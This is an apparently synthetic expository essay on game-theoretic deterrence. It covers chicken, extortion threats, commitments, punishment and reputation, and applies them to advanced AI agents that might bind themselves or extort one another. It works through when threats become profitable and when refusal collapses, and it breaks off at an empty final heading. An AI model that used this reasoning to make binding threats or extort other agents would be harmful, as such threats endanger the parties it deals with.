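# Why commitments to punish may fail to keep the peace between advanced agents

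## Threats, commitments and the game of chicken

Deterrence is the attempt to prevent harmful conduct by making others expect to suffer for it. Among agents that can hurt one another, it often rests on commitments: each agent makes known that it will refuse threats, or punish whoever makes them, so that nobody finds a threat worth making. The economist Thomas Schelling developed much of the theory in the 1950s, using unions, house buyers and governments as examples. Artificial intelligence researchers have since taken it up because AI systems may be able to commit themselves and inspect one another in ways that people cannot. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, lists extortion and carrying out threats among the ways powerful AI systems could fail to cooperate, with potentially disastrous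 results.

A threat here is an agent's declared intention to harm another agent unless it complies, where carrying out the harm would also hurt the agent making the threat (the threatener). The other agent is the target. If the target does not comply and the threatener carries out the harm, this is an executed threat, and it leaves both worse off than if nobody had made a threat. Punishment is harm done in response to conduct the punisher wants to deter, such as making a threat. A target that threatens to punish its threatener makes a counterthreat.

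### Games and equilibria

A game consists of players, the actions available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. Payoffs are numbers that measure how much a player wants an outcome. A strategy specifies what a player would do in every situation it might face, including situations that never arise. Game theorists call a strategy mixed if it randomises between actions, for instance by taking one with probability 5/6 and another with probability 1/6, and pure if it does not.

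A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own strategy. The basic reason for using the concept, according to Myerson (2009) in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, is that the players cannot all believe a prediction that is not an equilibrium, since at least one of them would respond by doing something else. If a game has a single equilibrium, this argument determines what rational players do. Many games have several, and in those games the argument rules out other predictions but does not determine which equilibrium the players will reach.

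An equilibrium is strict if every deviation makes the deviating player worse off. It is weak if some player could switch to another strategy and do just as well.

When players move in sequence, a Nash equilibrium can include a threat that a player would not carry out if the time came, because the threat is only meant to deter the other player from letting that situation arise. Subgame perfect equilibrium is a refinement that rules out such empty threats by requiring every planned action to still be the player's best choice when the time comes to take it.

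### Chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each can dare (keep going) or swerve. Each driver most wants to dare while the other swerves, and the worst outcome for both is that both dare. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) uses the following payoffs, with the row driver's first in each cell.

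| | Column driver dares | Column driver swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Row driver dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| Row driver swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

The game has two pure equilibria, and in each one driver dares while the other swerves. Both are strict, because switching alone would lower the daring driver's payoff from 5 to 3 and the swerving driver's from 1 to −9. Mutual swerving is not an equilibrium, because either driver could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by daring.

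The game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each driver dares with probability 1/6. If a driver thinks the other will dare with probability p, daring is worth −9p + 5(1 − p), or 5 − 14p, and swerving is worth p + 3(1 − p), or 3 − 2p. A driver randomises only if the two are equal, which happens when 12p = 2, so p = 1/6. When both drivers dare with this probability, neither can do better by changing strategy. They crash in 1 case in 36, and each gets 3 − 2/6, or about 2.67, on average, which is less than the 3 each would get if both could be trusted to swerve.

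Clashes are much more common in a mixed equilibrium when they do the players little harm. Myerson describes a game closely related to chicken in which two people may each claim an asset worth 99. If only one claims it, that person gets it. If both do, they fight and each loses 1. Anyone who makes no claim gets 0. In the mixed equilibrium each claims with probability 0.99, so they fight about 98 per cent of the time and on average gain nothing.

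The payoffs of chicken don't determine which equilibrium the drivers will play. Each prefers the one in which the other swerves, and if both act on the expectation of getting their favourite, both dare and get −9. Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out that this disagreement also makes it harder to reach a settlement. For example, an agreement to toss a coin for who dares and who swerves is worth 3 to each driver. A driver who expects the mixed equilibrium, which is worth 2.67, should accept, but one who expects to dare while the other swerves would give up 2 by accepting. Each driver also has a reason to claim that it expects the other to swerve, whatever it really believes.

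### Winning by giving up a choice

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, found a way out of the deadlock that favours whoever uses it. He argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". If one driver speeds up until he can no longer stop, and the other sees this, the other has to yield. In the table above, a row driver who can only dare leaves the column driver a choice between 1 and −9. In the popular version, the driver throws the steering wheel out of the window. The other driver must see him do it, because otherwise he gains no influence over the other and has lost the means to avoid a crash.

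A commitment is a step of this kind, because it binds an agent to act as stated even when it would later prefer not to. Schelling's example of a house sale shows how a commitment could work when no lives are at risk. A house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000 for the house, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. At a price of $17,000, the house would now cost him $22,000 in total, so he would rather walk away, and the seller knows this. The seller must then choose between $16,000 and no sale, and will sell if $16,000 is still worth taking.

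Schelling acknowledged weak points in the example. The seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet, or he can bind himself first to a price of, say, $19,000. If both men bind themselves before either learns of the other's commitment, there is no sale, although both would have gained from one. Later writers described commitment races, in which agents hurry to commit before others do because moving first gives them an advantage.

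In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling later recalled that he first had the idea as a graduate student and then saw it in practice during several years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. The idea also changed game theory. According to Myerson, most theorists of the 1950s studied what groups of players could achieve together, an approach that assumed players could commit themselves. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who did much to build the modern theory, credited Schelling with showing how much depends on whether players can do so.

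### Alice's threat against Bob

A driver's commitment to dare is unconditional. Schelling noted that a threat is more complex, because the threatener has to bind itself to do one thing if the target complies and another if it does not. Such a commitment is conditional, meaning that what it binds an agent to do depends on what the other agent does or has committed to.

Tobias Baumann's *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* gives a simple example. Alice and Bob own $10,000 each and value money in proportion to its amount. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money but cost her $500 to press, and she threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000. For the threat to work, she needs to commit to pressing it if and only if he refuses. If she committed to pressing it whatever he did, Bob would lose everything either way and have no reason to pay. It is easy for her to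 commit to not pressing it if he pays, because she would then have no wish to spend $500 on hurting him.

The hard part for Alice is binding herself to the threat. If she merely announces it and Bob refuses to pay, she can keep $10,000 by leaving the button alone or end up with $9,500 by pressing it. She leaves it alone, and Bob, who foresees this, refuses. The plan "press if Bob refuses", paired with Bob's paying, is a Nash equilibrium of the sequential game, but it is not subgame perfect. Clifton makes the same argument about one-off threats in general, then lists ways a threat can become credible. A threatener who meets many targets can build a reputation by following through. People often do follow through at their own expense. In experiments on the ultimatum game, where one person proposes how to split a sum and the other can accept or leave both with nothing, responders typically turn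 down unfair offers. AI systems that answer to human operators, or that have picked up humanlike habits in training, might act similarly. A threatener can also remove its own option to back down, which is the method that matters most here.

If Alice can do that, she chooses whether to make a binding threat, and Bob chooses a policy of either yielding or refusing if she threatens him. Each cell lists Alice's final wealth first.

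| | Bob yields if threatened | Bob refuses if threatened |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes a binding threat | $11,000 / $9,000 | $9,500 / $0 |
| Alice refrains | $10,000 / $10,000 | $10,000 / $10,000 |

This game has two pure equilibria. "Threaten, yield" is strict, because Alice would lose $1,000 by refraining and Bob would lose $9,000 by refusing. "Refrain, refuse" is weak. Alice would lose $500 by threatening a Bob who refuses, but Bob would lose nothing by switching to a policy of yielding, because nobody is threatening him. His indifference makes the equilibrium without threats easy to lose.

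This game resembles chicken. Threatening or refusing to pay corresponds to daring, while refraining or yielding corresponds to swerving. Each side prefers a different equilibrium and would like to convince the other that it will not give in, but if neither gives in, the outcome is terrible for Bob and bad for Alice. A payment only moves $1,000 from one to the other, whereas carrying out the threat destroys $10,500 of the $20,000 between them. In another essay, *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann observes that the payoffs have the same structure as haggling over the gains from a trade, because once the threat is in place, both sides do better with a payment than without one.

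The differences come from the bottom row. When both drivers swerve in chicken, each regrets not having dared. When Alice refrains in the threat game, Bob gets the same whether he planned to yield or to refuse, so he has no incentive to stand firm. Chicken also has a mixed equilibrium in which the drivers sometimes crash, but the threat game has no equilibrium, pure or mixed, in which Alice executes a threat. If there is any chance that she will threaten, Bob does strictly better by planning to yield, and if he plans to yield, she does strictly better by threatening for certain. Alice can therefore end up executing a threat only if the two play parts of different equilibria, with Alice playing her part of "threaten, yield" and Bob his part of "refrain, refuse". Clifton, who uses different numbers for a game with the same two pure equilibria, names uncoordinated choice between them as one way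 this could happen.

Only Alice has a button here. When both sides can make binding threats over the same prize, Clifton treats the choice of whether to commit as a game of chicken, in which the crash happens if both commit to incompatible demands.

Baumann proposes three ratios for judging how attractive a threat is. The first compares the $1,000 Alice gains if Bob yields with the $500 she loses if she presses the button, which gives 2. The second compares the $1,000 Bob loses by yielding with the further $9,000 he loses if he refuses and she presses it, which gives about 0.11. The third compares the damage the button does to each of them, and is 20 because Bob loses 20 times as much as Alice. Baumann's rule of thumb is that extortion works well only if the first and third ratios are above 1 and the second is below 1. A button that cost Alice $5,000 would lower the first ratio to 0.2, and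 a demand for $9,000 would raise the second to 9. Both equilibria would remain, but these changes would alter how confident Alice must be that Bob will yield before the threat is worth the risk, and how much more Bob stands to lose by refusing than by yielding.

The table also leaves out effects beyond a single encounter. If paying Alice invites others to try the same thing, yielding may cost far more than $1,000. Baumann suggests this is one reason so many people feel strongly that one should never give in. Carrying out a threat may also frighten future targets or put off future trading partners.

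### What makes a peaceful equilibrium unstable

"Refrain, refuse" is a peaceful equilibrium in which nobody threatens, because everyone expects a threat to fail. Such an equilibrium is unstable if small errors, changes of belief or changes in the order of moves lead away from it, though it may still last a long time if nothing disturbs it.

Errors matter because of Bob's indifference. Even a slight chance that Alice threatens him by mistake makes yielding the better policy.

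A change in beliefs can also break the peace, even if no one makes an error. A driver in chicken who thinks the other will dare with probability 20 per cent expects a payoff of 2.6 from swerving and 2.2 from daring, and so swerves. If the estimate falls to 10 per cent, the expected payoffs become 2.8 and 3.6, and the driver dares, although the payoff of each outcome is the same as before. Schelling held that in games with several equilibria, anything that draws the players' attention to one of them can lead them to expect it and so to play it. Myerson applies this to property, where a shared understanding of who owns a thing tells one person to claim it and the other to defer. Peace that depends on shared expectations can therefore end if those expectations are lost.

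The outcome depends on who commits first. If Bob visibly binds himself to refuse before Alice acts, she refrains from threatening him, but if she binds herself first, he pays. Schelling therefore advised targets to show their obstinacy before the threatener commits, because showing it afterwards can only bring on the harm.

### Which agents count as advanced

Advanced agents here are agents that can bind their own future conduct and inspect or predict one another. Clifton lists three abilities that machine intelligence may change: making credible commitments, modifying oneself or building successor agents, and modelling other agents. An AI system could combine these abilities by rewriting its own decision procedure and letting another system check the result. This would be something like throwing out the steering wheel in a game of chicken, and the system could do it whenever it chose.

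Schelling thought it remarkable that neither people nor nations have a simple, universal way to commit themselves, and that most of the methods they try are ambiguous or unreliable. He imagined a society in which the words "cross my heart" are absolutely binding. If everyone there knows the lowest or highest price that everyone else would accept, bargaining ends as soon as someone makes a binding offer, so each person tries to make one first. Advanced agents would be closer to this situation than humans are, though how close is an open question. But Clifton notes that AI systems lack some of the means humans evolved for showing resolve, such as visible anger, and that a system nobody can interpret may have trouble convincing others of anything.

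Better prediction may not remove the danger. Baumann considers the extreme case of two agents that can read each other's source code and simulate each other perfectly. Perhaps the target is the kind of agent that refuses, and the threatener foresees this and makes no threat. But it is just as plausible, he writes, that the threatener verifiably commits to follow through, and the target foresees this and gives in. With perfect prediction on both sides, Alice and Bob still face the same two equilibria, and foreseeing each other's choices does not settle which one to play. Uneven prediction may even favour the weaker predictor, because the other agent can see its commitments but it cannot see the other agent's.

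## Why an equilibrium without threats is easily lost

Good prediction leaves Alice and Bob with two equilibria, so it matters how well each equilibrium withstands mistakes. The weak point of "refrain, refuse" is that Bob's policy of refusing can protect him only by changing what Alice expects. Once she has made her choice, refusing leaves him no better or worse off than yielding if she refrained, and it costs him a further $9,000 if she made a binding threat. Game theorists say that yielding weakly dominates refusing, because it is never worse and in at least one case it is better.

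### The trembling-hand test

Reinhard Selten proposed a test for such equilibria in 1975. It supposes that players make occasional mistakes, called trembles, so each action has a tiny probability of happening even if the player never intends it. An equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if, for some pattern of trembles, every player's strategy remains a best reply as the trembles shrink towards zero.

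Suppose Alice means to refrain but makes a binding threat by mistake with probability ε. Bob then expects to lose $1,000 × ε if his policy is to yield and $10,000 × ε if it is to refuse. Yielding saves him $9,000 × ε on average, so it is the better policy however small ε is, and "refrain, refuse" fails the test. "Threaten, yield" passes, because Bob still does best by yielding if Alice occasionally forgets to threaten, and Alice still does best by threatening if Bob occasionally refuses.

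The test doesn't account for how much is at stake. If Alice makes one mistake in a thousand encounters, refusing costs Bob an extra $9 per encounter on average. If she makes one in a million, it costs him less than a cent, so he might reasonably not bother to change his policy.

The result also depends on which mistakes agents are assumed to make. In the comments on Armstrong's *The Evil AI Overlord List* (2012), Vladimir Nesov asked whether ignoring all blackmail would still be wise in a world full of "stupid" blackmailers who threaten everyone although nobody pays. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asked in reply why there should be more of them than of equally stupid anti-blackmailers, who attack anyone who would give in. If each anti-blackmailer attack did the same $10,000 of damage as Alice's button, refusing would be as good as yielding once there were nine such attacks for every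 ten mistaken threats. But mistaken threats seem more likely than these attacks. Threats benefit the agent making them wherever targets yield, so an agent that has learned to threaten in one setting may carry the habit into another, whereas attacking those who would yield brings the attacker no direct gain.

### How many refusers it takes to deter a threat

Alice will often be unsure what a target would do. Baumann observes in *Factors of extortion scenarios* that extortion becomes more feasible when most agents are likely to give in, and pointless when all of them refuse and are quick to punish. The numbers in his example allow a more exact statement. Suppose Alice meets a target from a population in which a share q would refuse, and she can't tell which targets those are. A threat gains her the amount she demands, D, if the target yields. It loses her the cost of pressing the button, c,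 if the target refuses. Her expected gain is

(1 − q)D − qc

and this is negative only if q is greater than D / (D + c). With a demand of $1,000 and a cost of $500, the threshold is 1,000 / 1,500, or 2/3. If 70 per cent of targets refuse, she loses $50 per threat on average. If 60 per cent refuse, she gains $100. The same formula applies to a single Bob if q is the probability that Alice gives to his refusing.

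Threats are easier to deter when carrying them out costs the threatener more. If pressing the button cost Alice $5,000, it would be enough for one target in six to refuse. A target able to hit back could raise her cost, provided she believed it would do so.

Larger demands make deterrence harder. When 80 per cent of targets refuse, a demand of $1,000 loses money on average, but any demand above $2,000 is profitable if the remaining 20 per cent would still pay. When 90 per cent refuse, demands above $4,500 are profitable on the same condition. If those who yield would pay any sum short of all they own, about 95 per cent of targets would have to refuse to make every demand unprofitable. This is a worst case, since some targets who would pay $1,000 would refuse to pay $9,000, but a refusal rate of two-thirds is still not safe when threateners can choose how much to demand.

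### How refusal wears away

An example shows how a population could lose its refusers. The example has many targets like Bob, 90 per cent of whom refuse, and many threateners like Alice, who can't tell refusers from yielders. In each round, every target starts with $10,000 and meets one threatener. Each policy then spreads or shrinks in proportion to its average payoff. Biologists use this rule, called replicator dynamics, to describe reproduction, and economists use it to describe learning by trial and error.

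At first nobody threatens on purpose, because the share of refusers, 90 per cent, is well above the threshold for a $1,000 demand. But one threatener in a hundred threatens by mistake. Refusers end the round with $9,900 on average and yielders with $9,990, and the share of refusers slips to 89.9 per cent. Threats remain rare and mostly fail for a long time, but the share of refusers keeps falling and drops below two-thirds after 167 rounds. If only one threatener in a thousand made the mistake, this would take about 1,670 rounds.

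Deliberate threats are profitable when the share of refusers is below two-thirds. Suppose half of the threateners notice this and start making them. Refusers now average $5,000 and yielders $9,500, so the share of refusers drops from 67 to 51 per cent in one round. A threat is now worth about $230 to Alice on average, so the other threateners have a reason to start making them too. Once they all do, every refuser loses everything and only yielders remain.

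Returning to an equilibrium without threats is much harder than losing it. In a population of yielders, a single target who switches to refusing gives up $9,000 and deters nobody, because threateners still expect payment. Deliberate threats would stop only if more than two-thirds of the targets switched together.

When no one makes threats, even by mistake, refusers and yielders do equally well, so the share of refusers can change by chance alone. This random change, called drift, is as likely to raise the share as to lower it, but if the share falls below the threshold, the same collapse follows.

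An equilibrium without threats is easily lost partly because refusers protect everyone, including targets who would yield. As long as Alice can't tell targets apart, a yielder among many refusers is as safe from deliberate threats as they are, and suffers less from mistaken ones. Refusal under these conditions fits Baumann's description of measures against extortion in general as a public goods game, in which each agent is tempted to leave the work to others.

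### Retaliators and mice

Biologists met the same weakness when they tried to explain why animals of the same species seldom fight to the death. In many snake species, for example, males wrestle without using their fangs. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) tested whether such restraint could benefit the individual animal as well as the species. They simulated contests in which two animals took turns choosing whether to fight conventionally, fight dangerously or retreat. An animal gained 60 points for winning and lost 100 for a serious injury, with smaller losses for scratches and smaller gains for saving time. Each dangerous move had a 10 per cent chance of causing a serious injury.

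They ran 2,000 contests for each pairing of five strategies, four of which matter here. Hawk always fights dangerously. Mouse, which later writers call dove, never fights dangerously and flees from an opponent that does. Retaliator fights conventionally until its opponent makes a dangerous move, then makes one in return. Prober-Retaliator behaves much like Retaliator, but it occasionally tries a dangerous move first and continues only if the opponent doesn't retaliate. The table gives each row strategy's average score against each column strategy.

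| | Against Mouse | Against Hawk | Against Retaliator | Against Prober-Retaliator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 29.0 | 19.5 | 29.0 | 17.2 |
| Hawk | 80.0 | −19.5 | −18.1 | −18.9 |
| Retaliator | 29.0 | −22.3 | 29.0 | 23.1 |
| Prober-Retaliator | 56.7 | −20.1 | 26.9 | 21.9 |

Retaliation deters reckless fighting. In a population of Retaliators, a Hawk averages −18.1 while a Retaliator averages 29.0. But a Mouse also averages 29.0, because neither a Mouse nor a Retaliator attacks first, so the Mouse's unwillingness to hit back makes no difference.

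Maynard Smith and Price called Retaliator an evolutionarily stable strategy, roughly one that no rare mutant can beat once most of a population has adopted it. Their formal definition also requires that if a mutant does as well against the common strategy as that strategy does against itself, the common strategy must do better against the mutant than the mutant does against itself. Retaliator fails this condition because it and Mouse both score 29.0 against Mouse, so Mice can drift in. They also noted that a real population would always contain some young, old, sick or injured animals that behave like Mice whatever their genes.

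A population of Retaliators stays stable with a few Mice in it, but more Mice make aggression profitable again. If a share m of the population are Mice and the rest are Retaliators, a rare Prober-Retaliator has an average payoff of 56.7m + 26.9(1 − m). This exceeds the Retaliators' 29.0 once Mice make up more than about 7 per cent, and Maynard Smith and Price found that Prober-Retaliator then replaces Retaliator as the main type. A rare Hawk does better than Retaliators only when Mice exceed about 48 per cent, so occasional probing can return at a much lower share of Mice than all-out fighting.

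The population does not collapse as Bob's did. Once probing is common, Mice score only 17.2 against the probers while Retaliators score 23.1, so Mice decline and willingness to retaliate recovers. A Prober-Retaliator backs off when its opponent hits back, so retaliating helps the retaliator within the same contest. A Hawk never backs off, and against a Hawk a Mouse scores 19.5 and a Retaliator −22.3. An Alice who has bound herself to press the button won't back off either, so resistance to binding threats cannot sustain itself as resistance to bluffs and tentative probes can.

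Maynard Smith and Price pointed out that if the best reply to a Hawk is to retreat, an animal would gain by being "maniacal" in a way that others could recognise and could not fake. They suggested male elephants in musth as a possible case. During musth a dark fluid runs down the animal's face, and other elephants keep out of its way.

### Which side makes more mistakes

Mistakes by targets can have the opposite effect to mistakes by threateners. Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, studied this in the ultimatum game, where a refused offer leaves both players with nothing. If proposers believe that responders will accept anything, they offer as little as they can. In other equilibria, proposers offer more because responders would refuse small offers. These equilibria have the same flaw as "refrain, refuse", because a responder never gains money by refusing a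 positive offer it has already received.

The players in Gale and colleagues' model belong to large populations of proposers and responders that learn by replicator dynamics rather than by reasoning about the game. A small fraction of each population, which Gale and colleagues call noise, has misread the game and learned a strategy suited to a different one. In most of their calculations, they spread these confused players evenly over all possible strategies.

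Gale and colleagues calculated the offers that proposers would settle on when dividing 40 units, with 1 as the smallest possible offer. When both populations were equally noisy, proposers offered 7. When responders were ten times as noisy as proposers, the offer was 9. When proposers were ten times as noisy as responders, it was 2 or 3, and when they were a hundred times as noisy, it was 1. The absolute amount of noise made little difference as long as the ratio stayed the same.

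To explain the pattern, Gale and colleagues simplified the game to two offers. A high offer gives each player 2. A low offer gives the proposer 3 and the responder 1 if the responder accepts, and gives both 0 if the responder refuses. The game has the same structure as the threat game, with the low offer in place of the threat. Responders learn to accept from mistaken low offers, just as Bob's population learned to yield from mistaken threats. But half of confused responders refuse, so confusion moves the share of refusers towards one half. That share is enough to deter low offers in this game, because a low offer earns the proposer less on average than a high one once more than a third of responders would refuse it. Gale and colleagues proved that, with little noise overall, the refusing equilibrium can survive if responders are more than about 5.8 times as noisy as proposers. Otherwise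 the population always ends up accepting low offers.

They argued that responders are probably the noisier side, since people take less care when little depends on their choice, and a responder who receives a low offer loses little by rejecting it. In calculations where noise fell as the stakes rose, proposers settled on 9 out of 40 in all 16 combinations of settings.

However, this defence of refusal depends heavily on the payoffs. Gale and colleagues note that if the proposer got 5 from an accepted low offer instead of 3, half of the responders refusing would no longer be enough to deter low offers, and the refusing equilibrium would disappear whatever the noise ratio. The formula for Alice's threshold gives the share of responders who must refuse in each game, if D is what the first player gains when the other gives way and c is what it loses when the other refuses.

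| Game | First player's gain if the other gives way | First player's loss if the other refuses | Share of refusers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-offer ultimatum game | 1 | 2 | 33% |
| Same game, with 5 in place of 3 | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| Alice and Bob | $1,000 | $500 | 67% |
| Two-choice Best Shot game | 3.3 | 0.4 | 89% |

If confused targets in Alice and Bob's game were as likely to give in as to refuse, the share of refusers would fall to a level at which threats pay. Refusal could survive only if more than two-thirds of the confused targets happened to refuse. Even if all of them did, targets would have to be more than nine times as noisy as threateners, according to the equations of Gale and colleagues with Alice and Bob's payoffs.

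The last row of the table comes from the Best Shot game, in which each player would like the other to pay for a public good. The first player can contribute little and leave the second to choose whether to pay. Experiments by Prasnikar and Roth, which Gale and colleagues discuss, found that people playing a game of this type ended up close to the outcome in which the second player gives in and pays, while people playing the ultimatum game did not. Gale and colleagues attribute the contrast partly to the larger share of refusers that the Best Shot game requires. If they are right, refusal should be harder to sustain in any game where the gain from a successful threat is large compared with the loss from a failed one.

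Gale and colleagues expect that in the very long run random shocks would move even their noisy populations to the accepting equilibrium, although they think this would take too long to show up in laboratory experiments. They also found that populations on their way to accepting everything often spend a long time near a refusing equilibrium first, which an observer could easily mistake for stability.

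Finally, the equilibrium in which responders refuse low offers survives only among learners that respond weakly to small differences in payoff. If every responder switched immediately to any strategy with even a slightly higher payoff, one mistaken low offer in a million would be enough to end refusal. An agent that quickly finds and acts on small advantages, and judges each encounter separately, would therefore stop refusing sooner than a careless one.

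### When threateners can see who refuses

In *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021) doubt that noise explains refusal at all. In the model of Gale and colleagues, confused responders are spread over the whole range of possible demands, so on average they insist on about half of the sum. Everyone else learns to accept very little. Most of the noise therefore raises demands, and they argue that this bias produces most of the result. When they changed the model so that a mutation moved a player's strategy only a small step up or down, offers and demands fell, and only much higher mutation rates restored them.

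Akdeniz and van Veelen also compared such models with experiments. If refusing an offer only costs the responder money, lower minimum acceptable offers should be more common than higher ones. But when they pooled eight studies in which people had stated their minimum in advance, more people had set it between 25 and 50 per cent of the sum than below 25 per cent. They conclude that refusal must bring some benefit that the noise models leave out.

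They propose that refusers benefit because others treat known refusers better. Refusing a bad offer still costs the responder money, but a responder who is disposed to refuse can earn more overall if proposers find out in time. Akdeniz and van Veelen simulated populations in which a proposer learns the responder's minimum with a fixed probability. When that probability was zero, responders accepted very low offers. As it rose, responders demanded more, and proposers made better offers even to responders they knew nothing about, since any of them might refuse. This happened even when the probability was below one.

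The strongest reply to the argument from weak dominance is that Alice may be able to tell who refuses. If she can, yielding no longer dominates refusing, because a target's policy affects whether she threatens it at all. Refusers also stop protecting yielders, because she can threaten only those who yield.

A small extension of the Alice and Bob game shows that this reply needs very little observation to keep an existing peace. Suppose Alice learns a target's policy with probability s, then threatens yielders and leaves refusers alone. If most targets already refuse, she makes no deliberate threats against targets she knows nothing about. A yielder loses $1,000 whenever she recognises it, while a refuser loses $10,000 whenever she threatens it by mistake. With one mistaken threat per hundred encounters, refusing is the better policy if s is above about 9 per cent. With one per thousand, the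 threshold falls to about 1 per cent.

Peace is much harder to restore once it is lost. If most targets yield, Alice threatens everyone except the refusers she recognises. A yielder then loses $1,000 in every encounter, and a refuser loses $10,000 whenever she fails to recognise it. Refusing is better only if she recognises refusers more than 90 per cent of the time. In the two-offer ultimatum game, the same calculation gives 50 per cent, because an unrecognised refuser gives up only the 1 unit it could have accepted. The success of refusal in ultimatum games is therefore weak evidence that it would become established against threats to destroy everything a target has.

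Accuracy matters as well as frequency. Suppose Alice acts on what she observes but sometimes mistakes a refuser for a yielder, or the reverse. Each refuser she misjudges loses $10,000, and each yielder she judges correctly loses $1,000. Even if she never threatens by accident, refusers lose less on average than yielders only if Alice is wrong less than one time in eleven.

Targets have reasons to make it harder for a threatener to tell who will give in. Akdeniz and van Veelen note that responders with high minimums want proposers to know them, while those with low minimums would rather hide them. They treat the chance of observation as fixed, but acknowledge that it would probably evolve too. Baumann notes that a target gains by appearing unwilling to give in, whatever its real policy, so a threatener should believe only signals that require a sacrifice or are hard to fake. A target can send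 such a signal by publicly announcing that it will never give in, so that doing so later would destroy its credibility. Agents that could inspect each other's decision procedures might not need such signals, though a threatener that could be inspected might commit itself to threatening even those who refuse.

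## Whether a promised punishment would be carried out

When Bob refuses, pressing her button costs Alice only $500. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann gives Bob a button too, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If Bob is certain to press it after Alice carries out her threat, the result is the same as if only Alice had a button and it destroyed $2,500 of her money and $11,000 of his. Bob starts with $10,000, so the last $1,000 has to come out of something else he values, such as future income.

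Punishment on this scale makes threats much easier to deter. If every target that refuses also punishes, a $1,000 demand stops being profitable once 2/7 of targets refuse, compared with 2/3 without punishment. The ratio of Alice's possible gain to her possible loss falls from 2 to 0.4, well below the level at which Baumann expects extortion to work.

Even unreliable punishment can make threats unprofitable. If a refuser punishes with probability r, a failed threat costs Alice $500 + $2,000r on average. Threats lose money if r is above about 8 per cent when 60 per cent of targets refuse, 25 per cent when half refuse, and about 92 per cent when 30 per cent refuse.

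Punishing an executed threat raises the damage from $10,500 to $13,500, so Bob's button reduces the total damage only if it makes executed threats at least 22 per cent rarer. Baumann adds that a willingness to use counterthreats may escalate a conflict, and that other agents may be unable to tell whether Bob is preparing to punish threats or to make them.

### Bob's choice after the harm

All this assumes that Bob would press the button. But once Alice has carried out her threat, his $10,000 is gone, and punishing her would cost him another $1,000 and recover nothing. If they will never meet again, nobody else is watching and Bob cares only about his own money, he will not press it. Alice can foresee this, so she expects a failed threat to cost her $500, as before. For the same reason, her own threat was empty until she found a way to bind herself to carrying it out.

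Baumann mentions another policy of punishing the threat itself, whether or not Alice carries it out. Bob could pay the $1,000 and then press his button. Alice would end up $1,000 poorer than if she had left him alone, and Bob would lose $2,000 instead of $11,000. But once he had paid, he would still have no reason to press the button. Alice could also extend her threat by binding herself to press her button if Bob either refuses or retaliates.

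People may not reason this way after someone has harmed them. Baumann thinks it is psychologically easier to commit to retaliation than to extortion. He suggests that the prospect of retaliation, for instance through the courts, may be a main reason extortion is fairly rare. An agent with no desire for revenge needs another reason to punish, and one possibility is that future threateners will learn what it did.

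### The chain-store paradox

In *The Chain Store Paradox*, Selten (1974) showed that this reason is harder to justify than it looks. In his example, a chain store has branches in 20 towns, and a local rival in each town decides, one town after another, whether to open a competing shop. If the rival stays out, it gets 1 and the chain gets 5. If it enters, the chain can share the market, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war, which gives each 0.

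It seems sensible for the chain to fight the early entrants to frighten off the rest. If its readiness to fight in the first 17 towns keeps all 17 rivals out, it earns 91 in total, even if it shares the last three markets. If ten of the 17 enter anyway and it fights them all, it still earns 41, compared with 40 from sharing every market.

In Selten's chain-store game, a chain faces one potential rival in each of 20 towns, in turn, and can respond to entry by starting a price war or sharing the market. In the last town the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it will share the market, and the last rival will enter. A price war in the 19th town therefore cannot change what happens in the 20th, so the chain will share there as well. The same argument applies to every earlier town. The only subgame perfect equilibrium is that all 20 rivals enter and the chain never fights. Selten found the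 argument valid but did not expect people to behave that way, and he concluded that explaining human behaviour would require a theory of limited rationality.

If Bob faces a known number of threateners one after another, the same reasoning applies to him. He won't punish the last one, so he gains nothing by punishing the one before.

### How a small doubt restores deterrence

Two articles from 1982 offered a different answer, which keeps the players rational but makes the rivals slightly unsure what the chain prefers. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) supposed that the chain might be "strong", meaning that it prefers a price war to sharing the market. A "weak" chain prefers to share, but it can fight to pass for a strong one.

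Suppose a rival gains 1/2 if the chain shares and loses 1/2 if it fights. The rival will enter only if it thinks the chance of a fight is at most 50 per cent. If the chain then fights, the rivals update by Bayes' rule, dividing their earlier probability that the chain is strong by the probability they gave to a fight. Because they gave a fight a probability of at most a half, their suspicion that the chain is strong at least doubles. A chain with several rivals still to come therefore needs very little initial suspicion to deter entry. The table shows how strongly a rival must suspect that the chain is strong to stay out.

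| Rivals left, including this one | Probability above which the rival stays out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 12.5% |
| 4 | 6.25% |
| 10 | about 0.1% |

In Kreps and Wilson's example, the rivals start with a suspicion of 10 per cent. Everyone stays out until three rivals are left, and the third from last enters. A weak chain then fights with probability 1/3, which makes the overall chance of a fight 40 per cent. If the chain fights, the suspicion rises to 25 per cent and the next rival is indifferent between entering and staying out. If it shares, everyone knows that it is weak and the remaining rivals enter. With a starting suspicion of only one in a thousand, rivals would stay out as long as more than ten were left, because even a weak chain would be certain to fight.

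In *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, Milgrom and Roberts (1982) reached a similar result with a chain that always finds fighting costly. The chain's rivals think there is a small probability that it follows a fixed rule, such as always fighting or always sharing. As this probability approaches zero, so does the chance of a price war, but the chance that the prospect of one deters a rival does not fall to zero. Milgrom and Roberts trace Selten's result to his assumption that the chain's payoffs are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Reputation can matter even if every rival knows that the chain is weak, as long as each is unsure whether the others know it.

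### Where reputation fails

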